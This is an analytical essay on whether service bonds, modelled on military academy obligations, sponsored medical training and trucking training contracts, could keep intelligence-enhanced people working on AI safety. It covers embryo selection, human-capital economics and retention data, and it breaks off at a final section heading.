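# Service bonds for enhanced people: military, medical and sporting precedents, and whether they could secure work on AI safety

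## What is a service bond, and why consider one for enhanced people?

Some researchers who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be dangerous want to raise human intelligence so that more people can work out how to make AI safe. The plan depends on what those people choose to do. Someone with greatly enhanced intelligence could do safety work, meaning research, engineering or policy work intended to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. They could also go into medicine or finance, or take a well-paid job building the AI systems that these researchers consider dangerous.

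Armies, health ministries and sports ministries face a milder form of this difficulty when they pay to train people and then want those people's work. They usually use a service bond, an agreement to work for a set time, or in a set field, in return for education, training or another benefit, with a penalty for leaving early. Military cadets serve as officers after a free degree, and sponsored medical students go to districts that are short of doctors. A sponsor (the state, institution or funder that pays for the benefit) might also use a service bond with an enhanced person. An enhanced person is someone whose abilities were deliberately raised, before birth or in adulthood, above what they would otherwise have been.

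### What advocates expect enhanced people to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for the strategy in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution to AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend) from one that only looks good. They suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein might catch their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt frontier AI development first, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades. Whether enhanced children would grow up in time is a separate problem.

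They are fairly relaxed about motives, because humans come "pre-aligned", in their phrase, with the same basic social feelings as everyone else. They concede a principal-agent problem, meaning that a person hired to do a job has interests that differ from the employer's. They expect to manage it by starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly, and putting them in a well-designed institution with good incentives. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that people have some chance of telling kind people from somewhat sociopathic ones. Neither page mentions a duty to serve.

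That approach suits adults, because a funder can watch how they treat colleagues before offering them anything. But Yudkowsky and Soares themselves speak of a genetically engineered team, and a funder can't observe how altruistic an embryo is.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement and posts as tsvibt, considers what work enhanced people would choose. HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is the risk of human extinction or something comparable. The essay accepts as valid the objection that many of the extra smart people would work on making AI more powerful, but offers several replies. Smarter people should find it easier to follow an argument to its consequences, so more of them would see the danger unaided, including those who run AI research. If a large number of obviously brilliant people called AI lethal, ordinary researchers would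 find it harder to keep their morale up. And if human geniuses were already curing diseases, the public would have less reason to take a risk on AI. Benson-Tilsen admits that very clever people can also talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes concrete to them. These arguments give some reason for hope about enhanced people as a population, but the essay offers no data on what any group of exceptionally able people has chosen to do.

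The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), collects every reason Benson-Tilsen could find for the opposite view, including some that Benson-Tilsen does not believe. Very intelligent people may lean towards technical, ambitious, puzzle-like work on computers, such as AI research. The field also offers money and status, and AI companies could actively recruit enhanced people. Children who grow up hearing warnings about AI will also hear about its salaries. Alignment, by contrast, offers newcomers few decisive experiments, and society pays little for work whose benefits are distant and shared.

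A reader's comment under the essay comes closer to evidence. The commenter, assuming an IQ of 145, estimated that about 11 million people score higher and observed that almost none of them are trying to do anything about AI risk. The commenter cut the estimate to 7.5 million after an objection, and it could be off by much more, but the argument doesn't need an exact count. Ten years earlier, one could have answered that these people had never thought about AI, but that answer is now much weaker. A generation raised among people who take the danger seriously might still choose differently. Even so, the comment is a fair reason to doubt that ability alone leads people into safety work, and that doubt makes a bond appealing.

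No advocate of enhancement appears to have proposed a service bond. The closest published proposals concern how long enhanced soldiers should serve. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that a regime that coerces people into enhancement might also coerce them into AI research, and that parents who choose enhancement might be the sort who enlist their children in their own ideologies. A service bond would work just as well for committing able people to building AI as for committing them to safety work.

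The same essay assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, because restricting it to morally good people is "largely infeasible" and ethically fraught. Open access matters for a bond because a sponsor can ask for years of work only in exchange for something the other person can't easily get without the sponsor. If enhancement becomes cheap and widely available, the sponsor loses that bargaining power. It would be greatest in the early years, when enhancement is expensive, or with people who could not otherwise pay.

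### The routes to enhancement and their present state

Companies already sell one route to enhancement, embryo selection. A couple going through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) has several embryos tested, and a company ranks them by a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny statistical effects of many DNA variants on a trait. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) names four American firms that score embryos for traits such as height, IQ and disease risk: Genomic Prediction, Nucleus Genomics, Herasight and Orchid. Nucleus offers predictions of intelligence and screening for some 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents "have your best baby"* (CBS News, 2026). The firm says it can find a 14-point IQ gap between a couple's embryos, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ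 gap* (Komando, 2026).

The predicted IQ gap between the best and worst of ten embryos is about twice the gain from choosing the best over one picked at random. Suppose a genetic score explains 12% of the differences in IQ between people. Its predictions then have a standard deviation of about 5 IQ points (the square root of 0.12, times 15), or about 3.7 among siblings, who share half their DNA. The best of ten embryos would on average be 1.5 sibling standard deviations above the middle, and the worst as far below. The gap between them would be about 11 points, but the gain over a random embryo would be only 5 or 6, and less if the score works worse within families than between them. Porneso adds that such scores capture about 10% of a trait on average, that they are noisier for people without European ancestry, and that ranking hardly works with fewer than five embryos. In December 2025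 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated that current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of such screening.

Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind people enhanced by more than a few IQ points. Benson-Tilsen uses "strong" amplification to mean gains of 30 or 50 points, and the favoured route to these is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome carries a great many favourable variants. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) estimates that ten standard deviations of selection on today's polygenic scores would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Biologists cannot yet do this, mainly because nobody fully knows how to put such a cell into the chemical (epigenetic) state from which an embryo develops normally.

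The companies that edit embryos have more modest aims, and two have stopped work. Bootstrap Bio did so in late 2025, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, and Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 (Undark, 2026). Both had talked about preventing serious disease. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, now runs Origin Genomics, which is testing the repair of disease-causing genes (Stein, 2026). United States law forbids making a baby from an edited embryo. Another company, Preventive, has looked at working abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, a reporter told the broadcaster KQED.

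The prospects for enhancing adults are weaker. The *Overview* gives two or three standard deviations as an optimistic upper limit for editing genes in the living brain, because the brain has mostly finished developing and many cells would escape the edit. The editing machinery is also difficult to deliver and damages DNA. Brain implants offer fewer than ten thousand connections but would probably need more than a million, and Benson-Tilsen notes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

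### The parts of a bond

Every service bond starts with a benefit, such as money or training. Bärnighausen and Bloom (2009), in *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas*, reviewed 43 studies of schemes that pay health workers to practise where too few others will, with payments ranging from $1,358 to $28,470 per year of service in 2000 dollars. An enhancement, like a medical degree, would be a benefit that the recipient can't hand back. This is one reason sponsors of medical training demand money from people who leave.

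In return, the person owes a duty, normally for a number of years. The duty may be narrow, such as one post in one hospital, or wide, such as any practice in any district that is short of doctors. A wide duty leaves the person more freedom but gives the sponsor more to check. A bond can also restrict someone to a field.

Who signs a bond, and at what age, matters more for enhanced people than for most others. A trained nurse who signs at thirty knows the work and what other employers pay, while a school-leaver who signs at seventeen or eighteen promises years of a job they haven't tried. The school-leaver also can't know what their outside option (the best alternative job or life open to them) will be when they have to serve. In some arrangements, a parent signs for a child or alongside one.

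The penalty is usually a sum of money. Some sponsors also require a guarantor, a relative or other person who must pay if the bonded person does not serve. The sponsor can then collect from the guarantor when the bonded person has no savings or has moved abroad. With a guarantor, leaving also hurts someone the bonded person presumably cares about.

Finally, a service bond can end in four ways. A person can finish the term, be released from it (for instance because of illness), buy out the obligation early with a payment the agreement allows, or default, which means failing to serve without an agreed release or payment. Buy-outs are common, and all but four of the 25 programmes whose results Bärnighausen and Bloom pooled offered one. Some programmes let people leave for half of what they had received, without interest, which made the money in effect a cheap student loan. Others asked for the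 full sum plus interest at 2% to 10%, or the full sum plus a penalty of up to 100%, and one formula was triple the loan plus interest. Few young doctors could afford the highest prices.

### Five types of scheme

Bärnighausen and Bloom sort the medical schemes by when the person commits, what the money may pay for, and whether the person owes service, repayment or both.

| Type | When the person commits | When the money comes, and for what | What the person owes |
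|---|---|---|---|
| Service-requiring scholarship | Before or early in training | During training, for education | Service |
| Educational loan with service requirement | Before or early in training | During training, for education | Service and repayment |
| Service-option educational loan | Before or early in training | During training, for education | Service or repayment, as the person chooses |
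| Loan repayment programme | After training | Usually after each period served, for study debt | Service |
| Direct financial incentive | After training | Usually at the start of service, for any purpose | Service |

A service-option loan can look just like a scholarship with a buy-out, since both let the person pay instead of doing the work. But scholarship managers usually charge more for release because they want the work, while managers of service-option loans are normally just as happy with the money. A sponsor of AI safety work would be in the same position as the scholarship managers, because a refund helps make AI safe only if it can buy the same work from someone else.

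The loan repayment programme is the gentlest of the five on both parties. The recipient is an adult who already has the training, and the sponsor pays as the service is performed. Many such programmes therefore need no buy-out clause, because a person who leaves stops receiving money. Enhancement can't work this way, because the person receives the whole benefit at the start and the sponsor then waits years for the return.

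Bärnighausen and Bloom's review excludes military programmes and schemes for research posts, both of which are closer to the present question than rural medicine is. They excluded military programmes because armies have more control over their members than civilian institutions have over citizens, and research posts because medical researchers commonly have very different motives from people who treat patients. Much safety work is research, so the review's figures can be applied to it only with caution.

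### Three cases

The simplest case is an adult who agrees to serve in return for enhancement. They can read the contract, take advice, compare offers and say no. The arrangement resembles a direct financial incentive, with the benefit first and service afterwards, except that the benefit is a change to the person's own brain, and nobody can predict what they will want to do after it.

A young person who signs a service bond in return for a scholarship is in the same position as a cadet or a sponsored medical student. Whether or not they are already enhanced, the sponsor pays for their schooling and they owe service in return. There are many precedents for this arrangement, but also many doubts about how well an eighteen-year-old can judge a promise that lasts until age thirty.

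None of the five types fits a child enhanced before birth, because each begins with a commitment by the person who will do the work, and the child agreed to nothing. Parents or a state chose the enhancement, and any promise of service would be theirs. The *Overview* lists the baby's inability to consent among the problems of germline engineering, and adds that parents could also choose genes for exceptional health and sanity. Choosing those genes may answer a worry about harm to the child, but it gives a sponsor no claim on the child's career.

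Embryo selection, which companies already sell, and germline engineering, which Benson-Tilsen expects to work, both enhance people before they can consent to a bond. Adults could negotiate terms before being enhanced, but the methods for enhancing adults may never do much. A sponsor who wants the agreement of someone enhanced as an embryo would have to wait until that person is old enough to sign and then offer something new, such as a scholarship. The bond would then be in return for the scholarship, and the young person could refuse the offer and keep the enhancement.

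## How does a bond hold someone, and when does it stop holding?

Unlike a machine, a skill that an employer pays for belongs to the worker, who can take it to another employer. Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) gave economists their standard account of this problem. Becker separated general training, which makes a worker more productive at many employers, from specific training, which helps only the employer who provides it. A machinist trained by the army can use the skill in a steel plant, and a doctor trained at one hospital can practise at another. A new employee who learns how one company's departments fit together gains little that other employers would pay for.

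Suppose general training adds 20,000 a year to what someone produces. If employers compete for workers, it also adds 20,000 to the wage other firms will offer. The firm that paid for the training must then match the offer or lose the worker, and either way it earns no return on the training. Becker concluded that firms in a competitive market provide general training only when the trainee bears the cost, usually through low pay while learning. In his notation, the trainee's wage is W₀ = MP₀ − k, where MP₀ is the value of what the trainee produces during training and k is the outlay on training.

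Becker's example of an employer that did not follow this rule was the American military. It paid for much of the training but then paid skilled people less than civilian employers would. It easily found students but lost many of its graduates, and re-enlistment was lowest among people with the skills that civilian employers wanted most. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. AI companies now lose people in a similar way. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's large internet firms in a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Nearly 70 of them came from one research team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and about 30 of those joined its competitor Tencent.

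Enhanced intelligence would be about as general as a benefit can be, since it is useful in almost any demanding job. Becker also described training that is useful only within one occupation, and people with such training tend to stay in that occupation. French lawyers, for instance, could not simply move to America for higher pay. Training in AI safety probably won't keep people in safety work, because someone who understands how AI systems go wrong is also valuable to the companies that build them.

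Becker discussed several ways a firm can keep trained people. It can pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, promise a pension that they forfeit by leaving early, or sign them to a long contract. If courts enforced such a contract, general training would in effect become specific to the firm, because the worker could not use it anywhere else. But American courts have largely treated long labour contracts as involuntary servitude. A service bond is weaker than such a contract, because the person can leave but must pay to do so.

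### The leaving condition

Whether the price of leaving is high enough depends on a simple comparison. A bonded person who thinks only about the consequences for themselves leaves when

n × g > P + c

Here n is the number of years left to serve, g is the yearly gain from taking the outside option, P is the penalty, and c is any other harm the person suffers by leaving, such as a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. g includes more than salary. Someone who badly wants to be a surgeon has a positive g even if surgery pays no better, and someone who thinks safety work is the most important job in the world may have a negative g.

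Suppose a person has five years left on a bond, would gain 40,000 a year by leaving, and would owe a penalty of 150,000. If c is zero and we ignore discounting (valuing later money less than money now), leaving brings 200,000 and costs 150,000, so the person leaves and is 50,000 better off. They would stay if their reputation or conscience were worth more than 50,000 to them.

The same penalty becomes more effective as the years pass, because the person has less to gain by leaving. With three years left to serve, they would gain only 120,000, so they stay. If the outside gain is 1,000,000 a year, a person who leaves with five years to go gains 5,000,000. The sponsor would need a penalty above that, more than 33 times the original, to make staying worthwhile.

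| Outside gain per year | Gain from leaving with five years left | When a penalty of 150,000 starts to hold the person |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 200,000 | With 3 years 9 months left |
| 150,000 | 750,000 | With 1 year left |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | With about 8 weeks left |

Many sponsors reduce the penalty as the person serves. If a penalty of 150,000 falls by 30,000 for each year served, the person always owes 30,000 for each year that remains. Someone who could earn 40,000 a year more elsewhere would therefore gain by leaving at any point in the term. Reducing the penalty is fairer to someone who has already served four years, but the bond no longer holds people more strongly as the term goes on, as it would with a constant penalty.

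A gain of 1,000,000 a year is plausible for someone who could work at a leading AI company. Anthropic spent about $107,000 a month per employee in one recent quarter (Kabir, 2026), which comes to nearly $1.3 million a year. OpenAI gave its employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's planned first public sale of shares was set to make its average employee worth over $40 million (Fore, 2026). These are all company-wide averages. *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (The Star, 2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, personally phoned a 24-year-old researcher to recruit him.

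### When a rival pays the penalty

An employer who wants a bonded person badly enough can pay the penalty as part of the offer. AI companies already do something similar. Many of their staff lose shares if they leave too soon, which works much like a bond. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that when Meta recruited from its competitors in 2025, its offers included compensation for those lost shares. Some of the packages were worth as much as $300 million over four years, so a penalty of 150,000 would hardly affect the negotiation.

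A penalty of 5,000,000 might hold someone. A company that has already offered all that a person is worth to it can't also pay 5,000,000 to the sponsor, so it must cut the offer or give up. But a company that expects to earn far more than 5,000,000 from the person's work can pay both. The sponsor then has to base the penalty on what the richest competitor would pay, and a court might well refuse to enforce one that large.

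A fixed penalty therefore has the weakest hold on the most able people, because other employers will offer them the most. The sponsor usually has to set the penalty years earlier, before anyone knows who the most able will be. Some people would do the work without any bond. A bond changes the decision only for people who would prefer to leave but would gain less by leaving than they would owe.

Money doesn't always decide whether someone stays. In mid-2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that none of its top people had so far accepted Meta's offers, according to TechSpot. Altman had an interest in saying this, and OpenAI did lose several researchers to Meta. OpenAI had responded to the offers with better pay and an appeal to its mission. Still, some of those who stayed probably turned down a great deal of money, and a sponsor of safety work would be relying on similar loyalty.

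There is also a theoretical argument that a bond should affect only who pays whom, not who leaves. By the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal right. Suppose a person would gain 200,000 by leaving, the sponsor values the remaining service at 100,000, and the penalty is 300,000. The person won't pay 300,000, but can offer 150,000 for a release, which leaves both better off than if the person had stayed. If the sponsor instead values the service at 500,000, it could keep the person without a bond by raising their pay by a little over 200,000.

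The argument assumes that bargaining takes no time or money, that both parties know what leaving is worth, and that the sponsor has the money. A charity might value five years of an enhanced researcher's work at 5,000,000 but be unable to pay that much. A bond would then give it a hold on the researcher that it could not afford to buy.

### Evidence from truck drivers

*Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training* (Hoffman and Burks, 2017) provides the best evidence on whether bonds work in private employment. Hoffman and Burks studied a large American trucking company, which they call Firm A. It trained thousands of new drivers a year for their commercial licence, in a course that took two or three weeks. Private schools often charged several thousand dollars for a similar course. At first Firm A's training was free, and drivers had no obligation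 to stay. From 2002 the company charged new drivers $3,500 to $4,000 if they left within 12 months. Some years later it changed to an 18-month contract, with a penalty that started at about $5,000 and fell by about $65 for each week of service.

The company could not introduce the first contract everywhere at once because each state where it had a training school had to certify the contract. Three schools began using it in early spring 2002 and another that autumn, and one never did. Hoffman and Burks could therefore compare the change in quitting at schools that had just adopted a contract with the change at schools that had not. They used records from five schools between 2002 and 2009 and allowed for differences between schools, the state of the economy and the drivers' characteristics.

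Both contracts had a modest effect, reducing the rate of quitting by about 15%, or by 20% to 24% if each school is allowed its own underlying trend. Hoffman and Burks also simulated the drivers' decisions. In the simulation, 30% of drivers were still at the company after 60 weeks with no contract, compared with 43% with the 12-month contract.

The timing of quitting under the 12-month contract fits the leaving condition. The penalty stayed the same all year, so workers should have had more reason to stay and avoid it as the remaining weeks ran down. The largest reductions in quitting did come in the second half of the year. Quitting then jumped once the year was up, so the contract had only delayed some of the departures.

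The effect of the 18-month contract is harder to explain. It was especially strong in the last six months, when the penalty had dropped from about $1,600 to almost nothing. The simulation predicted the largest effect early on, because a driver who wants to leave under a falling penalty does best to wait for it to shrink. Hoffman and Burks suggest that some drivers valued finishing the contract, either because future employers would think better of them or because it seemed the right thing to do. In the leaving condition, these motives are part of c. Drivers may also have taken 18 months as a target, or not understood that the penalty was falling. The data can't separate these explanations, but a promise may itself help to hold someone even when the penalty for breaking it is small.

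Breaking the contract often cost less than the penalty it stated. Firm A pursued leavers through collection agencies and reported them to credit agencies, but collected only about 30% of what they owed. At that rate, the average leaver paid little more than $1,000, although some also ended up with a worse credit record.

The contracts' effect on retention was about the same for drivers who covered many miles a week as for those who covered few. But Firm A paid by the mile, so good drivers earned more by staying. Among leavers who answered a survey, only 12% had gone to another long-haul trucking job, while 48% had left trucking or were unemployed. Driving skill was probably worth more inside the company than in most of the jobs that leavers took. An enhanced researcher's ability would be worth more elsewhere than with the sponsor, unless the sponsor's pay also rose with ability.

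There is less evidence on better-paid workers. Hoffman and Burks cite a study of Michigan inventors in which enforcing non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a competitor for a time, reduced turnover by 8%. They also cite a survey of part-time business students by the economist Colleen Manchester. Most of the students had help with fees from their employer, and 42% of those had to stay for at least a year after the degree. Compared with students who had no service requirement, those with a long one were less likely to expect to leave within a year, but those with a short one were more likely to. Hoffman and Burks add that skilled workers may be better at renegotiating their contracts, which would make bonds less effective for them than for truckers.

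### Who signs a longer bond

A sponsor who finds five years too short can ask for ten. This doubles the value of the service if the person stays, but also doubles what someone with a good outside option gives up by staying. People who expect excellent alternatives therefore have the most reason to refuse, so a longer term may leave the sponsor with weaker candidates. It may also discourage people who only want the benefit and attract those who are sure they want the work. Military academies face the same trade-off when they consider a longer commitment.

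These are selection effects, differences between groups caused by who joined rather than by what the scheme did to them. Firm A's contracts produced hardly any. Drivers who signed a contract were no more or less productive than those hired before contracts were introduced, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about 2%. Hoffman and Burks think this is because newcomers had little idea how good they would be at long-haul driving, so the able ones had no special reason to stay away. They also warn that a much harsher contract might have changed who applied.

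Like the new truckers, an adult who signs before being enhanced can't know how able they will become or what employers will then offer. A scholarship candidate who was enhanced as an embryo and has years of outstanding exam results has a much better idea. A long bond would probably put off the most able people more often in the second group than in the first.

A benefit can also help an employer keep staff even when no bond is attached. Hoffman and Burks describe a later study in which Manchester found that staff turnover fell after a university began to reimburse tuition fees without requiring staff to stay. At least some of the effect came from the kind of people the programme attracted.

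### Attendance without effort

Even someone who serves the full term may not do the work the sponsor hoped for. Becker noted that an enforceable contract can at best fix the hours someone works, not how well they work, and that unhappy workers could perform so badly that the employer would be glad to release them. Firm A charged the penalty to drivers it dismissed as well as to those who quit. Its managers told Hoffman and Burks that this was to keep drivers who wanted to leave from getting themselves fired.

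A trucking company can also measure how much a driver does. It pays by the mile, so a driver who slacks off loses money that same week. This may be why productivity did not fall under the contracts, even though they kept some drivers who would rather have left.

A research sponsor has no such count. It can see whether someone comes to the office and writes papers, but a year without results may mean that the problem was hard, the idea was bad or the person had stopped trying. If the sponsor penalises the lack of results, researchers will choose projects that are certain to produce something. Judging effort is even harder in AI alignment if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, people today can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks good. A reluctant researcher could then spend years producing work that only looks good. No contract can require someone to have an original idea,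 and a sponsor who threatened to dismiss people without one would be threatening many of its honest researchers too.

### Promises made too early

The leaving condition assumes that a person already knows what the outside option is worth. Someone deciding whether to sign has to guess, often years ahead. Becker listed, as one of the facts to be explained, that people who invest in their own skills are more impetuous than people who invest in physical capital, and so more likely to make mistakes.

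Truck drivers make such errors even about a job they are already doing. In *Worker overconfidence*, Hoffman and Burks (2020) compared drivers' weekly forecasts of their mileage with the miles they drove over two years. The drivers persistently overestimated their mileage, and those with higher forecasts were less likely to quit. Their employer, Firm A, paid by the mile, so overconfident drivers also overestimated what they would earn by staying. Hoffman and Burks estimate that this overconfidence made the drivers moderately worse off and substantially increased the company's profits. An employer may therefore have little reason to correct the mistake.

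The Hechinger Report, an American education news organisation, interviewed 15 truckers who had gone through company training. Almost all of them had left before their contracts ended, though they had meant to finish them. Journalists tend to hear from people with complaints, so these interviews are weak evidence of how common early leaving is. The truckers had failed to foresee some of the job's conditions, and the employer is partly at fault in such cases. Many described long unpaid waits that nobody had told them about, and one had four days at home in four months, a quarter of what he said the company had promised.

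The drivers at Firm A were 37 years old on average, and school-leavers probably forecast worse. Military cadets, for example, often misjudge how long they will want to serve. An adult whose interests change after enhancement may also regret the promise. The sponsor will then have a researcher who stays only because of the penalty.

### Training that nobody would otherwise pay for

Bonds can still be useful despite these weaknesses, because without them there may be no training. Becker's solution, in which trainees pay by accepting low wages, fails when the training is expensive and the trainee is poor. A course of two or three weeks costs several thousand dollars, which is more than a new driver would earn in that time, so the driver would have to pay the company. Many could not have borrowed the money either. In one group of drivers for whom Hoffman and Burks had credit scores, the median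 was 564, compared with 723 for the United States. A bond lets such a person get the training in exchange for future work.

The bond also gives the sponsor more reason to train. In Hoffman and Burks's simulation, Firm A's profit per trained driver rose from $3,123 without a contract to $4,907 with the 12-month contract and $5,210 with the 18-month one. Drivers' welfare, which combines earnings with how much they liked the job, fell from the equivalent of $57,933 to $54,840 and $54,231 under the same two contracts. Drivers lost more than the company gained, though Hoffman and Burks caution that the combined total for both depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions.

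That comparison is with free training and no obligation, the best offer a trainee could have. Hoffman and Burks point out that banning such contracts might leave workers worse off, because firms might then train fewer people. Their own case only partly supports this argument, since Firm A had trained thousands of drivers without a contract and, in the simulation, made a profit on them. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) explain in *Beyond Becker* that real labour markets are less competitive than the one in Becker's analysis, so even without a contract, firms can sometimes recover the cost of general training by paying trained workers less than they produce.

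A sponsor of enhancement could not count on recovering its costs this way. AI companies compete hard for able people, and safety research may earn the sponsor no revenue. Without a bond, the sponsor would have to treat the enhancement as a gift and hope that enough recipients chose safety work. A wealthy philanthropist might accept that risk, but a health ministry or a small charity might not. Someone who could neither pay for enhancement nor borrow the money might then be able to get it only by accepting a bond.

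## Do military academies keep their most able graduates?

The US Military Academy at West Point, the Naval Academy at Annapolis and the Air Force Academy in Colorado charge no tuition for a four-year degree, but their graduates must then serve for years as officers. Each academy admits only 9% to 13% of applicants and produces about 1,000 graduates a year. Cadets have other good choices when they leave school, and they closely resemble young people who sign a service bond in return for a scholarship. Decades of records show how long they stay in the military.

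### From admission to the end of the term

Every West Point cadet signs a service agreement under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Cadets*, with the consent of a parent or guardian if the cadet is a minor. Students who resign before their third year begins keep their college credits and owe nothing, according to *Return on Investment in Graduates of the DOD Service Academies* (Reutter, Bishop and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) for the Defense Department. The agreement binds them once they enrol for the third year. In one typical class at the Naval Academy, 4.3% left in each of the first two years, 1.8% in the third and 1.0% in the fourth.

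A promise made at seventeen with a parent's signature has little binding force until the cadet confirms it at nineteen or twenty, after trying academy life. A sponsor could offer enhanced people the same trial period with a scholarship, but not with the enhancement itself, because nobody can give that back after two years.

Graduates must accept a commission if the Army offers one and serve at least five years on active duty. The full obligation lasts six years from commissioning, or up to eight if the Secretary of Defense so decides, and officers who leave active duty before then serve the remainder in the reserves. Costly training adds years. Air Force jet pilots and Army aviators owe ten years, and academy graduates who go on to the military's own medical school serve at least twelve.

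If a cadet breaks the service agreement, the Army can order them to serve up to four years in the enlisted ranks. Cadets it considers unfit to enlist, for instance after serious misconduct, may have to repay the cost of their education. Some have appealed against the debt and won. Serving officers have even less freedom to leave, because a resignation takes effect only when the service accepts it.

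These powers make an academy's bond much stronger than the kind in the leaving condition, which a person can always escape by paying the penalty. A rival employer can pay a recruit's debt but can't serve four years in the enlisted ranks for them. A charity or research institute would have no such powers, so it shouldn't expect as large a share of people to finish their service as the academies see.

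Congress has nevertheless made an exception for a few graduates with unusually good outside options. Cadets agree not to play professional sport for two years after graduating, but the Army may release up to five a year to do so, a limit that an amendment to the U.S. Code raised from three in December 2025. Those released serve in the reserves instead, for up to ten years, and help with recruiting. Their publicity may well be worth more to the Army than another lieutenant's service. The Defense Department had already relaxed its rules for athletes in 2015 and 2020, and Reutter and colleagues took those changes as a sign that the government would give up service to attract the athletes it most wanted.

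### Changes in the length of the term

The active-duty term was three years from 1950, four from 1962 and five under a law of 1964. In 1989 Congress raised it to six for people admitted from 1992 onwards, but it restored the five-year term in 1996, a few months before the first of them graduated. Nobody had to serve the sixth year, so the episode provides evidence only about recruitment.

That evidence is mixed. Born and Lehnus's *Fair Exchange* describes a 1995 national telephone survey that asked young people interested in the academies whether they would attend if accepted. Interviewers told a random half that the service obligation was five years and the rest that it was six. Among men, 75% of those told five years said they would definitely or probably attend, compared with 71% of those told six. Among women, the figures were 63% and 66%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

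People with real offers responded differently. The Navy reported that 23% of those who turned down a place at Annapolis gave the six-year term as the reason, and the Air Force found that it influenced more than 20% of refusals. These answers deserve more weight than the survey's, although some people may have named the obligation as an easy excuse. West Point saw no serious harm to recruitment, and both it and the Air Force Academy said the quality of their entrants had hardly changed. An academy has so many applicants for each place that it can lose some good candidates and still fill its class with others.

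Reutter and colleagues argue that the cost of the education is no reason for a longer term, although members of Congress who favoured one often cited it. That cost rose by 12.8% per graduate between 1996 and 2020, after inflation. But a longer term brings more years from the people who accept it and drives away some who would have accepted a shorter one, and neither effect depends on the cost. By the same reasoning, a very expensive enhancement might not be worth offering, but its price alone would be no reason to ask for ten years instead of five.

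### Finishing the term and staying after it

Most graduates finish their first term of service. Kirby, Thie and colleagues (2010), in *Diversity and the Success of Entering Classes at the U.S. Service Academies*, found that 91% of West Point's classes of 2001 to 2003 did so, more than in earlier classes. The rate fell from 95% to 89% at the Naval Academy and from 90% to 82% at the Air Force Academy. Not everyone who left early broke their promise, because an officer released when the forces are cut hasn't defaulted. Kirby and colleagues mention such cuts as one possible cause of the decline.

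Many West Point graduates complete their required service but leave soon afterwards. *Towards a U.S. Army Officer Corps Strategy for Success* (Wardynski, Lyle and Colarusso, 2010) reported that only 55% of graduates since the mid-1990s were still on active duty after five and a half years. Taken with the completion rates, this suggests that around three in ten left within about six months of finishing their term. The estimate is rough because the groups of graduates don't match exactly, but many were clearly waiting for their term to end, as truck drivers did with their 12-month contracts.

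Reutter and colleagues used personnel records from 2000 to 2020 to estimate whole careers, and found clear differences between the academies.

| Academy | Completed the first term, latest classes in Kirby and colleagues | Average years on active duty, Reutter and colleagues | Retention between 5 and 15 years, against officers from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point | 91% | 11.8 | Lower |
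| Naval Academy | 89% | 13.1 | About the same |
| Air Force Academy | 82% | 13.8 | Higher |

The Air Force Academy has the lowest completion rate and the longest average service. One likely reason for the long service is that it trains so many pilots, who owe extra years in return for learning to fly. Those pilots served 16.8 years on average. Some of the service in these figures was therefore required by a second bond and isn't evidence of loyalty.

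### Whether the ablest officers leave

Wardynski and colleagues worried mainly about losing talent. In the late 1970s, about 60% of officers who had come through West Point or on a Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) university scholarship stayed for eight years. By the mid-1980s, 40% did. After that, scholarship officers stayed at only half to two-thirds the rate of officers promoted from the enlisted ranks and ROTC officers without scholarships, even though scholarship officers were more likely to do well in demanding posts such as command. Wardynski and colleagues blamed civilian employers, who had begun to compete much harder for educated people.

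This comparison exaggerates the effect of talent. Soldiers promoted from the ranks have a strong reason to stay whatever their ability, because they have already served for years and the Army pays a pension after 20. The gap is also much smaller in Reutter and colleagues' later figures, which cover all the services. ROTC officers with scholarships served 12.6 years on average, and those without served 13.2.

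A better test is to compare graduates of the same academy. Everett Spain, an Army officer and professor at West Point, describes one such analysis of data from 2013 in *Keeping the “Best and Brightest” Junior Officers in the U.S. Military* (2024). In it, West Point graduates who ranked high on separate measures of performance and intellect were as likely as average performers to stay long enough to command a company, and more likely to stay until they became majors or rose higher. However, officers from ethnic minorities in this top group were much less likely to reach that later stage than their white counterparts or average officers.

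Once they have joined, West Point's ablest graduates don't seem more likely to leave than the rest. They presumably have the best outside offers, but the Army also gives them more reason to stay, including faster promotion and the chance to lead large units. Spain recommends telling them plainly that the Army values them, giving them difficult missions to run alone, and paying for two years at a leading graduate school. A sponsor of safety work could take similar steps, which might help more than a higher penalty for leaving.

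### Cash and choices

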